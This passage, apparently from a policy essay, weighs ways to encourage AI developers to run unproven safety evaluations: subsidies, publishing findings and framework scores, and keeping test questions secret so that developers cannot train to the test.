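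The planner could avoid both secrecy and compulsion by paying developers to try unproven tests. If it published everything it knew, running an unproven test would cost a developer about 0.1 more than the expected benefit. Paying one developer this amount for each of the 910 unproven tests would cost about 95. The 360 useful tests this uncovered would be worth about 1,600 to the other developers, after subtracting what they paid to run them. AISI already funds some exploration, including a bounty launched in 2024 for new evaluations of dangerous abilities. Payments could also cover tests that mainly benefit the public, if the planner was willing to pay more.

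Full publication comes last in the table because it gives nobody a reason to try an unproven test, but the table leaves out much of what publication can do. The Office of Senator Budd argues that open findings help future researchers, who may develop tests that no company would have tried. Publication can also change what developers want by affecting their reputations. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation. They scored the twelve safety frameworks between 8 and 34 percent. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 percent, so each company can see improvements that a competitor has already committed to.

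Publishing too much about a test can make it less useful, because developers may train their models to do well on it. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six developers whose customers chose between them partly on the basis of test scores. Keeping test questions and their weights private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests, but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation can suggest effects to look for but does not show how real companies would respond. The risk that developers will train for the test is a reason to keep the questions secret, but a body could still publish every developer's results, without asking anyone to follow advice whose basis they cannot see.
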